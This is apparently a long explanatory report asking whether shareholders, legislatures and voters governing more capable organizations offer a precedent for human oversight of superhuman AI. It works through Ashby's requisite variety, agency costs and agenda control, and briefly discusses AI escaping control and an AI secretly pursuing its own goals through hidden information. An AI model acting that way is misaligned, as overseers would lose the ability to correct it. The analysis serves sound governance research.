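# Shareholders, Legislatures and Voters as a Precedent for Overseeing More Capable AI

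## The argument from institutions and the terms it uses

A nurse who pays into a workplace pension usually owns, through the fund, a tiny part of several hundred companies, and one of them may well build aircraft. She could not design a wing or negotiate with an engine supplier, and she would learn little from the company's accounts. Nearly all of its tens of thousands of employees know something about the work that she does not. Its managers are still supposed to run the company for her and the other shareholders, and to a fair extent they do.

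Legislatures are in a similar position with the agencies they fund, as are voters with their governments. Some writers on artificial intelligence take these arrangements as evidence about how people might oversee an AI system more capable than themselves. They reason that if people of ordinary ability already govern organizations that no single person understands, an AI is not beyond control merely because it is more capable than its overseers. This report calls that reasoning the precedent argument. Other writers hold that the comparison fails. The argument is a reply to a worry that predates the field of AI safety.

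### Variety and the law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked that form out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where he used the word variety for the number of distinct elements an observer can tell apart in a set. A system's variety is the number of distinct states it can be in, and a controller's variety is the number of distinct responses it can make. The count depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions has 64 states, but a distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

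Suppose that twelve things can go wrong in a plant, that the operator has three levers, and that no lever gives the same outcome for two different faults. Each lever can then produce a particular outcome for at most one fault, so the operator can get the outcome she wants for at most three faults. However she responds, the twelve faults will lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes.

This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby usually wrote it with logarithms to base 2, which turn counts into bits. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R that of the controller's responses and V_O that of the outcomes, then

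V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

In the plant, V_D is about 3.58 bits and V_R is about 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, which again corresponds to four outcomes. Ashby's phrase "only variety can destroy variety" means that, for a given set of disturbances, only a controller with more responses can lower the bound.

The law is a piece of arithmetic about what will fit in a table. Ashby remarked that it "owes nothing to experiment", so no new device could overturn it. A new device can, however, make its assumptions false, and the one to watch is that each lever gives a different outcome for every fault. Ashby relaxed it himself. If each outcome appears k times under each lever, the bound becomes

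V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R

With k = 4, three levers may be enough to hold all twelve faults to a single outcome, because each lever now deals with four faults in the same way. His extreme case is the tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing without the animal having to respond. A shareholder's power to sell is a little like the shell, because selling ends her exposure whether the trouble is a badly designed wing or a foolish merger, though only at the price the market then offers.

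Responding also takes information, and Ashby showed that a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a channel of communication allows. The mathematician Claude Shannon had proved a matching theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. Ashby discussed the link between the two, for extremely complex systems, in a 1958 article, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*. One exercise in his earlier book describes a ship whose bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to a little over six bits a second. If the disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals together exceeded that rate, the bridge could not fully correct for them.

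### Why the law seems to rule out human control of AI

If a highly capable AI takes the place of the twelve faults, the disturbances are the things it might do that people care about, and the responses are whatever its overseers can notice and do in time. An AI that can act in more ways than people can tell apart, and faster than they can follow, raises V_D, while V_R stays roughly the same because human attention limits it. On the law's original assumptions, each doubling of the AI's consequential options then adds one bit to the range of uncontrolled outcomes.

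Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, cites the law in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as one of the results from control theory that bear on whether people can control AI at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues on practical rather than mathematical grounds that people struggle to monitor and override systems that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that an emergency off-switch may be of little use once an AI has done something irreversible. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for controlling the AI agents that companies deploy, reports that practitioners largely agree. They find that human review breaks down at the agents' pace, so machines have to absorb the variety while people set boundaries and answer for the consequences.

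*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit cannot be the only check on a fleet of AI agents that keeps producing new behaviour, but describes this as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof. The larger claim needs the same caution. We cannot tell from the law alone how much variety an AI has, or whether each new thing it can do calls for its own response. If many of its possible misdeeds call for the same response, k is large and the bound drops.

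Another qualification weakens the overseers' position. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), control depends on effective variety, meaning the responses a controller is actually set up to make. A boiler powerful enough for a blizzard will not keep the house warm if someone has configured it never to run at full power. Similarly, a board that could dismiss the chief executive but never would has less effective variety than its legal powers suggest.

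*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) generalizes Ashby's law into a law of requisite complexity, under which an efficient active controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. If that held for every kind of control, the nurse could have no control over the aircraft maker, and no parliament could control its tax office. Ashby's theorem is weaker because it concerns only the disturbances that threaten the few outcomes someone wants to protect, and much can happen inside a company without affecting those outcomes.

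Ashby did apply the theorem to politics, though. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany was commonly called total, but that under the theorem his power to regulate it was only one man-power, a claim Ashby left for the future to test. He also described a controller with a much smaller job, which only picks the target and leaves the rest to a regulator that must obey. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets the outcome it chooses despite any disturbances, and needs only enough variety to pick among the targets. The nurse and her fellow shareholders are in roughly this position. One large difference is that managers have interests of their own, whereas Ashby's regulator must obey.

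### Principals and agents

Economists describe this difference with the terms "principal" and "agent." The principal has the right to be in charge, and the agent works on the principal's behalf and usually knows more about the work. Stephen Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, gave an early definition and included "the state and the governed" among his examples, alongside employer and employee. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied the idea to shareholders and managers and noted that the same problem exists in all organizations, including government bureaus.

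An agent can have two advantages over its principal, which Arrow (1984) called hidden action and hidden information in *The Economics of Agency*. Hidden action is what the agent does that the principal cannot observe. Shareholders, for example, cannot follow in detail whether managers are deciding well, and they cannot infer it from profit, because profit also depends on luck. If the aircraft maker loses money, the cause may be lazy management or a recession.

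Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not. The principal may see clearly what the agent does and still be unable to judge whether it was the right choice. Arrow's example is a planned economy in which each factory knows its own productivity and the central planner does not. The factory has reason to hide how much it could produce, because the planner might set it a higher target. A legislature faces a version of this problem every year, when an agency that knows its own costs asks for a budget.

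Voters face both problems. They see little of what ministers do and have not read the briefings ministers act on. They also delegate through a chain, in which the legislature is their agent and the bureaucracy's principal, and some control can be lost at each step. Jensen and Meckling observed the same inside companies, where every level of management generates its own losses.

Those losses are the agency cost, which is what the principal loses because the agent has different aims and nobody can monitor it fully. Jensen and Meckling split it into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the residual loss from decisions that still do not serve the principal. Suppose a company would earn its owners $100 million a year under perfectly devoted managers. The owners spend $2 million on monitoring, the managers spend $1 million of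 the company's money on proving their good faith, and decisions that suit the managers better than the owners waste another $5 million. The agency cost is $8 million, and the owners are left with $92 million. It is generally impossible to reduce the agency cost to zero. Adam Smith, whom Jensen and Meckling quote at the head of their paper, expected "negligence and profusion" to prevail in any company whose directors look after other people's money. A positive agency cost supports his view only in part, since owners who cannot run the company themselves may still do far better by delegating.

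Agency rent, a different quantity, is what the agent gains, beyond the least it would accept, because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. Suppose an agency can do a job for either $60 million or $80 million, and only the agency knows which. A legislature that wants the job done in either case has to offer $80 million, so an agency with the lower cost keeps $20 million. Arrow worked through a similar case, in which a monopoly utility cannot tell its keen customers from its less keen ones. It has to leave the keen ones some of their gain, or they will choose the offer meant for the others. It can recover part of this gain, but only by selling the less keen customers less than would be efficient. A principal can often reduce the rent if it is willing to make another part of the bargain worse.

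Imperfect monitoring does not guarantee a rent. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson first wrote that AI agents "will" earn rents, then changed "will" to "could" after a reader, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets nothing extra. They say the size of the rent depends on the agent's private information, the task, the noise in the principal's estimate of the results and the competition among agents.

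The same terms have begun to appear in work on AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both the economic theory and the common law of agency to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) covers both people who delegate to AI and AI models that delegate to other models. It treats an AI that secretly pursues its own goals as a case of hidden information combined with divergent aims.

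### The argument in four premises

In these terms the precedent argument runs as follows.

1. Organizations have far more variety than those who govern them.
2. Their principals govern them well enough.
3. They do so by mechanisms that need no matching variety.
4. Those mechanisms would work on a single highly capable AI.

Therefore a lack of variety does not rule out human oversight of such an AI.

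The argument answers only one reason for thinking oversight impossible, so someone could accept it and still expect oversight to fail for other reasons. It is also compatible with Ashby's law of requisite variety. Auditors, courts and rival manufacturers supply a good deal of variety on a shareholder's behalf, and the claim is only that she need not supply it herself.

Few people would dispute that an aircraft maker has more variety than a nurse. A reasonable standard for whether principals govern "well enough" is that the principal ends up better off than without the agent and keeps the power to correct it. Zero agency cost cannot be the standard, since no institution meets it. Most of the dispute is about whether the mechanisms carry over to AI, and it depends on the capability gap, which is how far the agent exceeds the principal in knowledge, speed, strategic skill or awareness of possible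 actions. Shareholders also face such a gap, but the agents they oversee are human.

The economist Robin Hanson relies on the argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He notes that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest losses, and says that those who think AI is radically different need to argue for that view. Stuart Armstrong, who also writes on AI risk, rejects this reasoning because the economic models assume enforceable contracts, and institutions might be unable to enforce contracts against an advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson, who report his objection, doubt that the models can settle the question, since few of them include a principal less capable than its agent. Other critics object that organizations consist of people, which limits how far any organization's abilities can exceed those of the people who govern it.

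## How a simpler principal can govern a more complex organization

The nurse with the pension could never tell an aircraft maker's engineers what to do each morning, but the precedent argument doesn't depend on her being able to. Its third premise is that principals govern through mechanisms that don't require them to match the variety of the organization they oversee. Whether that is plausible depends on what "govern" means. It can mean commanding each act, keeping results within bounds, or choosing and dismissing the people in charge.

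A simpler principal cannot govern a more complex organization by commanding each of its acts because, under the law of requisite variety, a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of situations it must control. No chief executive governs a large company this way, let alone a shareholder.

A regulator that only has to keep results within bounds needs less variety, because it only has to counter disturbances that would push results outside those bounds. In *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) build this into the law of requisite variety and add that the regulator must have enough variety at every scale. A ministry that sets a single education policy for the whole country cannot suit towns with different needs, however many policies it can choose from. Towns that each set their own trade policy also fail, because trade requires a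 coordinated response.

According to *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014), a regulator that can respond on a large scale can work from a coarse description of its environment. This often lets a principal govern without detailed knowledge of the organization. For example, a board that can close a division needs to know that the division loses money, but doesn't need the maintenance record of every machine. The power to close a division is of little use, however, for getting one machine repaired.

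Choosing an organization's leader takes less information than the other ways of governing it. A board can pick one of eight candidates for chief executive with three bits of information, whether the company has fifty employees or fifty thousand. But this selection determines only who gives the orders, and what the company then does depends on the choices of the chief executive and all the employees below.

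### A small regulator facing a very large system

In the last two chapters of his 1956 book, Ashby argued that the variety of disturbances, rather than size itself, makes a system hard to regulate. That variety tends to grow with size because a system with more parts has more ways to go wrong. A regulator with fixed capacity can still choose where to use it. An ecologist might fight virus infections and neglect bacterial ones, and a legislative committee that devotes its year to defence has less attention left for hospitals.

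Such a regulator can lower its standards, which Ashby called a "somewhat trivial" solution but which principals use all the time. An owner content with any return above 5% has less to correct than one who insists on exactly 8%. The regulator can also gain capacity, for instance by hiring staff. If neither is enough, it can succeed only if the disturbances have less variety than they seemed to have, which Ashby called a constraint. Suppose a company has ten divisions, each of which can have a good or a bad year. That allows 1,024 patterns, but if all ten rise and fall with the price of fuel, only two occur.

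Repetition is one constraint that lets a simple regulator manage a complex system. In Ashby's example, a draught, sunshine or a cold object placed in the water can change the temperature of a heated water bath. If 400 such events occur in a year, there are 3⁴⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁹¹, possible sequences. No regulator could hold a separate plan for each sequence, but it needs only three responses, which it can reuse. A tax office can handle millions of returns with one set of rules for much the same reason. This simplification is safest where single failures are tolerable, because if any one disturbance could be fatal, the regulator has to get every response right.

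A complex system is also easier to control when its parts are separable. A machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 settings, has about 10⁷⁰ combinations. If each input affects only its own part, and the operator can see how well each part works, she can set the inputs one at a time in at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials. Ashby thought people take for granted how separable the world is. Otherwise, he wrote, turning a page might change the lights and set the table moving. A parliament relies on separability when it assigns health to one committee and defence to another, and it has problems when a decision in one field disrupts the other.

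These constraints are properties of the disturbances, and an intelligent agent may be able to remove them. Taxpayers, unlike the draughts a thermostat corrects for, look for gaps in the rules meant to control them. The British management theorist Stafford Beer, who built much of his work on Ashby's law, gave tax evasion as an example of a problem with more variety than the legislation meant to control it. He said the same of crime and police procedures in *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989). Relying on past problems to recur is therefore riskier for a principal overseeing a clever subordinate than for one controlling the temperature of a water bath.

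### Sharing the selection and building a second regulator

Ashby treated regulation as selection to explain how a regulator can achieve more than its own capacity seems to allow. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits of information. If one person supplies 2 bits and another 3, someone or something still has to supply the remaining 0.7. Similarly, a husband might rule out every car above £1,000, and his wife might narrow the rest to two and toss a coin. Ashby's law fixes the total needed but not who must supply it.

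In one exercise, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, the answer is nearly 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks one of three designs that others submitted, the answer is about 1.6 bits. Both answers are correct because Ashby's measure applies to an act of choosing, and the Queen chose among three designs while other people chose the dots. She governs the stamp in a real sense, provided that she would want at least one of the three.

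Selection in stages also lets a small regulator bring about a larger one. If the mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second, the owner of a delicate apparatus cannot correct it by hand, but he can order a voltage stabilizer. Choosing it from a catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer takes 1.6 bits of selection, and the device then makes more corrections than he could in a lifetime. Ashby calculated the gain for a less demanding case, a water bath that needs 100 one-bit corrections a day, or 36,500 bits a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the builder has amplified his effort about 36 times over a year.

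Ashby used the word "amplify" carefully. When a crane driver moves a lever, the engine lifts the load with energy from its fuel. The crane's designer sees a second source of power rather than amplification, but for the dock company's purposes the driver's power has been amplified. Regulation works the same way. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator cannot directly magnify its own capacity, but it can draw on other sources.

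In his example closest to an organization, twenty men must keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They cannot work all the controls by hand, but they may be able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners. Each air conditioner gets its information directly from the room, not through one of the men. Similarly, an aircraft maker's engineers use results from wind tunnels and test flights to shape the aircraft, even though no shareholder ever reads those results.

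Ashby ended by asking whether people might use their present powers to form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with the ills of society. He called these chapters somewhat speculative. The mechanism behind the suggestion is sound, but in his worked examples the person who chose the device knew what it was for and could tell whether it worked. Anyone can check a thermostat with a thermometer, but checking a regulator of society is much harder, and the arithmetic of selection doesn't show how to do it.

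*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a small modern case from machine learning, in which people trained software agents by comparing two short stretches of the agents' behaviour and choosing the one they preferred. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that 900 bits of this feedback were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It probably helped that people can recognise a backflip even if they cannot do one. As DeepMind (2017) explains, people's answers trained a "reward predictor", which then trained the robot, much as Ashby's small regulator produces a larger one. The feedback covered less than 1% of what the agents did.

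### Beer's two remedies

Beer turned these ideas into advice for managers. A regulator with too little variety can attenuate the variety it faces, amplify its own, or do both. Schwaninger and Ott (2023), in *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, give the example of a company in a complicated market. It can attenuate the market's variety by serving only some groups of customers, and amplify its own by adding sales staff or improving its information systems. A shareholder does both without thinking about it. The annual accounts condense a year of activity into pages of figures, and the managers turn a demand for profit into thousands of orders.

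Either remedy can be badly chosen. Beer pointed out that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer diagnosis did nothing to help manage the illness. Similarly, a legislature that can only approve or reject an agency's budget gains little from a report that distinguishes forty kinds of waste. Amplification depends on what the recipient can do with the message. A map reference is short but identifies one place precisely, because the map already contains the detail. An order to cut all costs by 10% is equally short, but in Beer's view it cannot be amplified in this way, presumably because nothing in it helps anyone tell a wasteful cost from a vital one.

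Delegation can also go too far. Beer warned that a company that buys another and leaves all its variety intact is likely to face a reverse takeover, in which the subsidiary ends up controlling its owner.

Schwaninger and Ott credit Beer with an idealized example of attenuation through a single rule. A factory takes clean water from a river and discharges dirty water downstream. An inspector who tried to police every way of polluting would face almost unlimited variety. The authority instead requires the factory to take its water from below its own outlet, so that any filth it releases comes back to it. The factory then has a self-interested reason to clean its discharge, and Schwaninger and Ott put its remaining variety at roughly one.

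The rule is elegant because the authority doesn't need to know anything about the chemistry. But it works only while the same things hurt the factory and the public. A factory that could filter its intake more cheaply than it could clean its discharge would go on polluting everyone further down the river.

### How much a vote can settle

A shareholder who votes yes or no on ten items a year can vote in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, so she supplies at most ten bits. She supplies fewer if her votes are predictable. If everyone knows she votes yes 95% of the time, each vote carries about 0.29 bits, and all ten carry fewer than three. Adding shareholders does not raise the limit on what the results can settle, because ten items that each pass or fail still carry at most ten bits.

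Suppose the company's staff make 1,000 two-way choices on each of 250 working days. Those choices contain up to 250,000 bits a year, while the owners supply ten. The organization has to supply the rest. Speaking about politics in a 1973 lecture, quoted in shiftN's *Systems Library*, Beer said that the occasional vote is "not a big enough variety amplifier." He wanted new institutions that would give citizens more amplification.

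But a few bits can decide among many possibilities if each one rules out about half of those that remain. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated contains about 10⁷³ atoms. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. If the searcher could instead ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, she would need about log₂ 10⁷³ ≈ 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second. At ten votes a year, the shareholder would need about 24 years.

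The method assumes that somebody has sorted the atoms and answers each question truthfully. In a company, the shareholder knows roughly what she wants, while the managers sort the options and describe them to her. If they misdescribe the two halves at any step, she discards the half that contains what she wanted and cannot recover it later. Even if all mistakes are honest, a 1% chance of error at each of 243 steps means the whole search succeeds only about 9% of the time (0.99²⁴³ ≈ 0.087). Asking some questions twice would catch many random errors, but not a manager who deliberately gives the same false answer both times.

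### When the agent writes the options

An agent can gain by controlling the options put to its principal, even if it never lies. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled an agency that wants the largest possible budget and has the sole right to propose one. Voters can accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a level the law has already set, such as last year's spending or zero.

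Take a voter whose ideal budget is 100 and who dislikes a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If the fall-back is 40, rejection leaves her 60 below her ideal. She will therefore accept anything up to 60 above it, and the agency proposes 160. For any fall-back Q below her ideal budget B, the most she will accept is

E = 2B − Q

If the median voter's ideal budget is 100, a fall-back budget of 80 limits the agency to 120, while a fall-back of zero lets it ask for 200. These figures assume that she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, but the direction of the effect does not depend on that assumption. Romer and Rosenthal proved that when the fall-back is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve and may increase it.

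Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one rather than go without, even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition. The result also counts against zero-base budgeting, a popular reform that makes agencies justify all their spending from zero. If the fall-back budget for an essential service really is zero, the agency can threaten voters or legislators with having no service at all. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that the reform could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline, especially if the reviewing committees are too busy to look closely.

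This simplified model has one vote, no rival proposals, and an agency that knows exactly what the voters want. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) also considers uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. When two candidates compete to offer the budget, the standard result is the median voter's ideal, which is 100 in the example. Romer and Rosenthal also recognized that a controlled agenda has advantages, since it always produces a decision and seems to use few resources in reaching one. The simplifications make it clear that the voter has no hidden information to worry about. She knows what the money will buy and what will happen if she refuses, she votes sensibly, and the result binds the agency. She still ends up with 160, which to her is exactly as good as the 40 she would have had with no proposal, so the agency keeps the whole gain from the arrangement.

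This voter needs a different fall-back, or a proposal from somebody who wants roughly what she wants. Better information or a more careful vote would not help her. The same is true of the Queen with her three stamps and the shareholder with her ten votes. Each can govern with very little variety because other people have already removed nearly all the possibilities, and each depends on those people to have kept the good ones.

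The third premise therefore holds only if the selection inside the organization already serves the principal. A thermostat meets this condition because someone built it to. Managers, officials and ministers meet it only to the extent that their own aims, or the penalties and rivals they face, lead them to offer options the principal would want.

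## How well shareholders, legislatures and voters govern

Whether the second premise of the precedent argument is true, that principals govern organizations well enough, depends a good deal on the standard.

### Obedience, bounded losses, or better than nothing

Obedience would mean that the agent always does what the principal would have wanted, which American company law does not require of directors. Heaton (2019) points out in *Corporate Governance and the Cult of Agency* that directors need not maximize current shareholder value except when they put the company up for sale.

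A more forgiving standard requires only that the principal's losses stay within some limit. Limited liability prevents shareholders from losing more than they paid for their shares, but voters have no such protection against a government that starts a disastrous war. A low average agency cost does not show that losses stay within a limit, because the worst year may be far worse than the average.

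The easiest standard to meet is that the principal does better by delegating than by not delegating. Suppose the company that would earn $100 million a year under perfectly devoted managers would earn only $30 million if its owners ran it themselves. With an agency cost of $8 million, the owners are $62 million better off for having managers. They would still come out ahead if the agency cost were $60 million, but few people would call that good government, so the principal must also keep the power to correct the agent.

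### Corporations

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership of America's large companies had separated from control. They examined who could in practice choose the board at each of the 200 largest companies outside banking. They judged that the managers could at 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. At these companies, shares were spread among so many owners that none had much influence, and the managers ran the shareholder voting process.

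Berle and Means described managers who held power and obeyed shareholders poorly, but that does not establish how much the shareholders lost. Jensen and Meckling later argued that people who buy shares expect managers to serve themselves to some extent, so they pay less for the shares. A founder who sells part of a company therefore bears much of the expected loss. The lower price protects buyers only against losses they can foresee, and some corporate fraud is never discovered.

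Many legal scholars have concluded that shareholders should have more power. Goshen and Squire (2017) reply in *Principal Costs* that this can make a company worse, because owners also cause losses when they exercise control. In their example, Mark, who knows little about finance, hires Peggy, a stock-market expert, to manage his portfolio, and keeps the right to fire her. When the portfolio does badly, Peggy tells him the trouble is temporary. Mark cannot tell whether she is brilliant and honest or lazy and lying, because the ignorance that led him to hire her also makes him a poor judge of her work. He may keep a bad manager, dismiss a good one, or demand so many reports that she has less time for the portfolio. Peggy may protect herself by choosing stocks that are easy to explain to him.

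Goshen and Squire define principal costs as losses that arise when owners exercise control, and agent costs as losses that arise when managers do. Both include losses from honest mistakes, which Jensen and Meckling left out of their model.

| | Owners exercise control | Managers exercise control |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | Mark dismisses a good manager after an unlucky year | Peggy picks a bad stock because her method is flawed |
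| Self-interest | One shareholder holds up a good deal to get better terms for himself | Peggy works less hard than she would on her own money |

Shifting control between managers and shareholders lowers the cost of one group's failings and raises the cost of the other's. Suppose that shareholders can replace the board once a year, that managers' failings cost them $8 million, and that their own mistakes cost them $1 million. A new rule then lets them dismiss the board at any time. The managers serve them more faithfully, which reduces the first cost to $5 million, but the shareholders panic after bad quarters and dismiss good people, which raises the second to $6 million. The total rises from $9 million to $11 million.

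This would explain why investors so often give up control. Investors in private equity funds typically commit their money for at least ten years, with no right to replace the managers. Google and Facebook adopted two classes of shares, which left public investors unable to replace the directors. According to Goshen and Squire, careful studies find no consistent relationship between shareholders' power and financial performance. If owners' control only ever reduced losses, companies whose shareholders have little power should do consistently worse than others.

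That finding fits Goshen and Squire's theory, in which each company picks the arrangement that suits it, but supports it only weakly. The studies would also find nothing if these rules hardly mattered or if researchers measured them badly. The finding does count against the simpler view that owners always gain from more control. Goshen and Squire also expect owners to misjudge managers more often in complex companies, which is a problem for treating shareholders as a precedent for overseeing more capable AI. The less a principal understands her agent's work, the less useful her power to dismiss him is, and past some point she might do better without it.

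Not delegating also has costs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) traces the idea of principal costs to Jensen and Meckling's model, in which a sole owner who runs her firm spends some of its value on her own comforts. If the nurse with the pension ran an aircraft maker herself, she would also waste some of its money, and she could not build the aircraft. She easily meets the standard of doing better by delegating than by running the company herself.

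### Bureaucracies

The German sociologist Max Weber doubted that politicians could ordinarily control their officials. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, he described the political master facing a trained official as a "dilettante" facing an expert, whether that master was a monarch, a parliament or a whole people. Officials have the training and the files, and they increase their advantage by keeping secrets. Weber still thought politicians had some recourse, and he wanted parliamentary committees to have the power to question experts under oath.

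In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen used the expert's advantage to predict the size of budgets. Suppose an agency carries out safety inspections that cost $60 each. The first is worth $100 to the legislature, and each further one is worth $1 less. The legislature would do well to buy 40, which cost $2,400 and are worth $3,220. The agency instead offers 81 inspections for $4,860, or none. Since 81 inspections are worth exactly $4,860 to the legislature, it has no reason to refuse, but it gains nothing. An auditor looking for waste would find none, because no single inspection costs more than it should, but the agency would be carrying out about twice as many as it ought to.

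Niskanen concluded that government is always too large. His conclusion assumes that the agency is the only supplier, knows what the legislature would pay and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that the legislature cannot find out the cost. If legislators knew that each inspection cost $60, they could ask for 40 inspections and pay $2,400. Critics also doubted that officials want large budgets for their own sake, because a budget spent entirely on inspections leaves nothing for extra staff or an easier life. Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about the money left over once they have done the job. His original model better describes the worst that could happen to a passive legislature than what legislatures usually get.

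*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) examines the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law and which many people thought was out of control. In the 1970s the FTC sued the country's largest oil producers and cereal manufacturers and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators attacked it in public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the advertising rule and the most controversial investigations.

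Until then Congress had held few hearings on the agency, which critics took as a sign that nobody was in charge. Weingast and Moran noticed that this evidence fits the opposite theory equally well. If an agency does what Congress wants because it knows Congress can punish it, Congress has little reason to hold hearings. So they tested whether the FTC's choice of cases followed the views of the senators who oversaw it.

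Weingast and Moran measured those views using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to members of Congress. The ratings alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. They then compared the ratings of the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee with the FTC's caseload from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, then a fairly new consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws on textile labelling and the protection of small businesses. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), a fuller version of the work, compares a model of an independent agency with a model of an agency that Congress controls.

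They attribute the clash of 1979 to a change of overseers. Only two of the subcommittee's fourteen members remained after the 1976 election, and average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. The subcommittee's average rating then dropped from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. The FTC was still doing work that the previous members had encouraged, and its new chairman had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee when they served. Rules take a long time to make or abandon. According to Muris's *Rules Without Reason* (1982), the agency had opened nineteen major rule-making proceedings by the end of 1978, and only five of them ended in final rules.

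The statistics stop in 1976, so the events of 1977 to 1979 illustrate the theory but don't test it. The data also cover only thirteen years and one agency, which leaves room for other explanations, most obviously the president's influence. According to the anonymous student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1987 that President Nixon had appointed two successive chairmen who cleared out political appointees and made the FTC an active consumer agency, while Congress mostly went along. *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* likewise objects that the theory of congressional dominance leaves out the president's power as leader of his party. However, Mitchell (1984), in *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983*, reviewed Congress's many attempts to influence the agency and found congressional oversight thorough. Congress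 probably did influence the FTC, but the correlations don't show how much of that influence was independent of the president.

When an agency has two overseers, one of them can also suddenly become stronger. Congress and the president both have a constitutional claim over the bureaucracy and often compete for control of it (Clinton, Lewis and Selin 2014). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not stop the president from removing FTC commissioners without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court did not let the president dismiss a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

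Even if Weingast and Moran are entirely right, control lay with a subcommittee whose members were, for most of the decade before 1977, well to the left of the Senate they acted for. Weingast and Moran concluded that agencies follow their committees well enough, but that the committees may not represent Congress. Giving Congress more power may then only give more power to a few of its members. They pointed to the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an agency's rule without passing a new law. It already appeared in 193 statutes, and they saw no improvement in the agencies concerned.

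### Voters

Voters have less time for policy than legislators do, and most know little about it. Whether this matters depends on what they have to decide. Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, counts a voter as competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. By that definition, a voter who knows almost nothing can still be competent if she has the right clue.

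Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, had already looked for such voters in California, where the 1988 ballot had five competing measures on car insurance. Insurers spent more than $65 million on the campaign, some of it through groups that looked like consumer organizations. Lupia surveyed voters about what the measures would do, such as which would introduce discounts for good drivers, and separated those who knew the insurance industry's position from those who did not.

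On each of the five measures, voters who knew little about the details but knew where the insurers stood voted within 2.5 percentage points of well-informed voters who also knew the insurers' position. Voters who knew neither the details nor the insurers' position differed from the same well-informed group by 8 to 49 points.

The match is less close than it looks. Lupia's knowledge score gave credit for wrong options that people had left blank, so someone who guessed at random had a 48% chance of counting as well informed. If the score counts only the options people chose and subtracts points for wrong ones, the gap grows to between 3 and 8 points for voters with the clue, and is between 11 and 36 points for voters with neither the clue nor the knowledge. The clue is still associated with a large difference, though people who know what the insurers want may also differ in other ways that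 affect their votes. Lupia also assumed that knowing more helps people vote for the policies they prefer, but knowing the facts did not have that effect on another California measure, Proposition 7.

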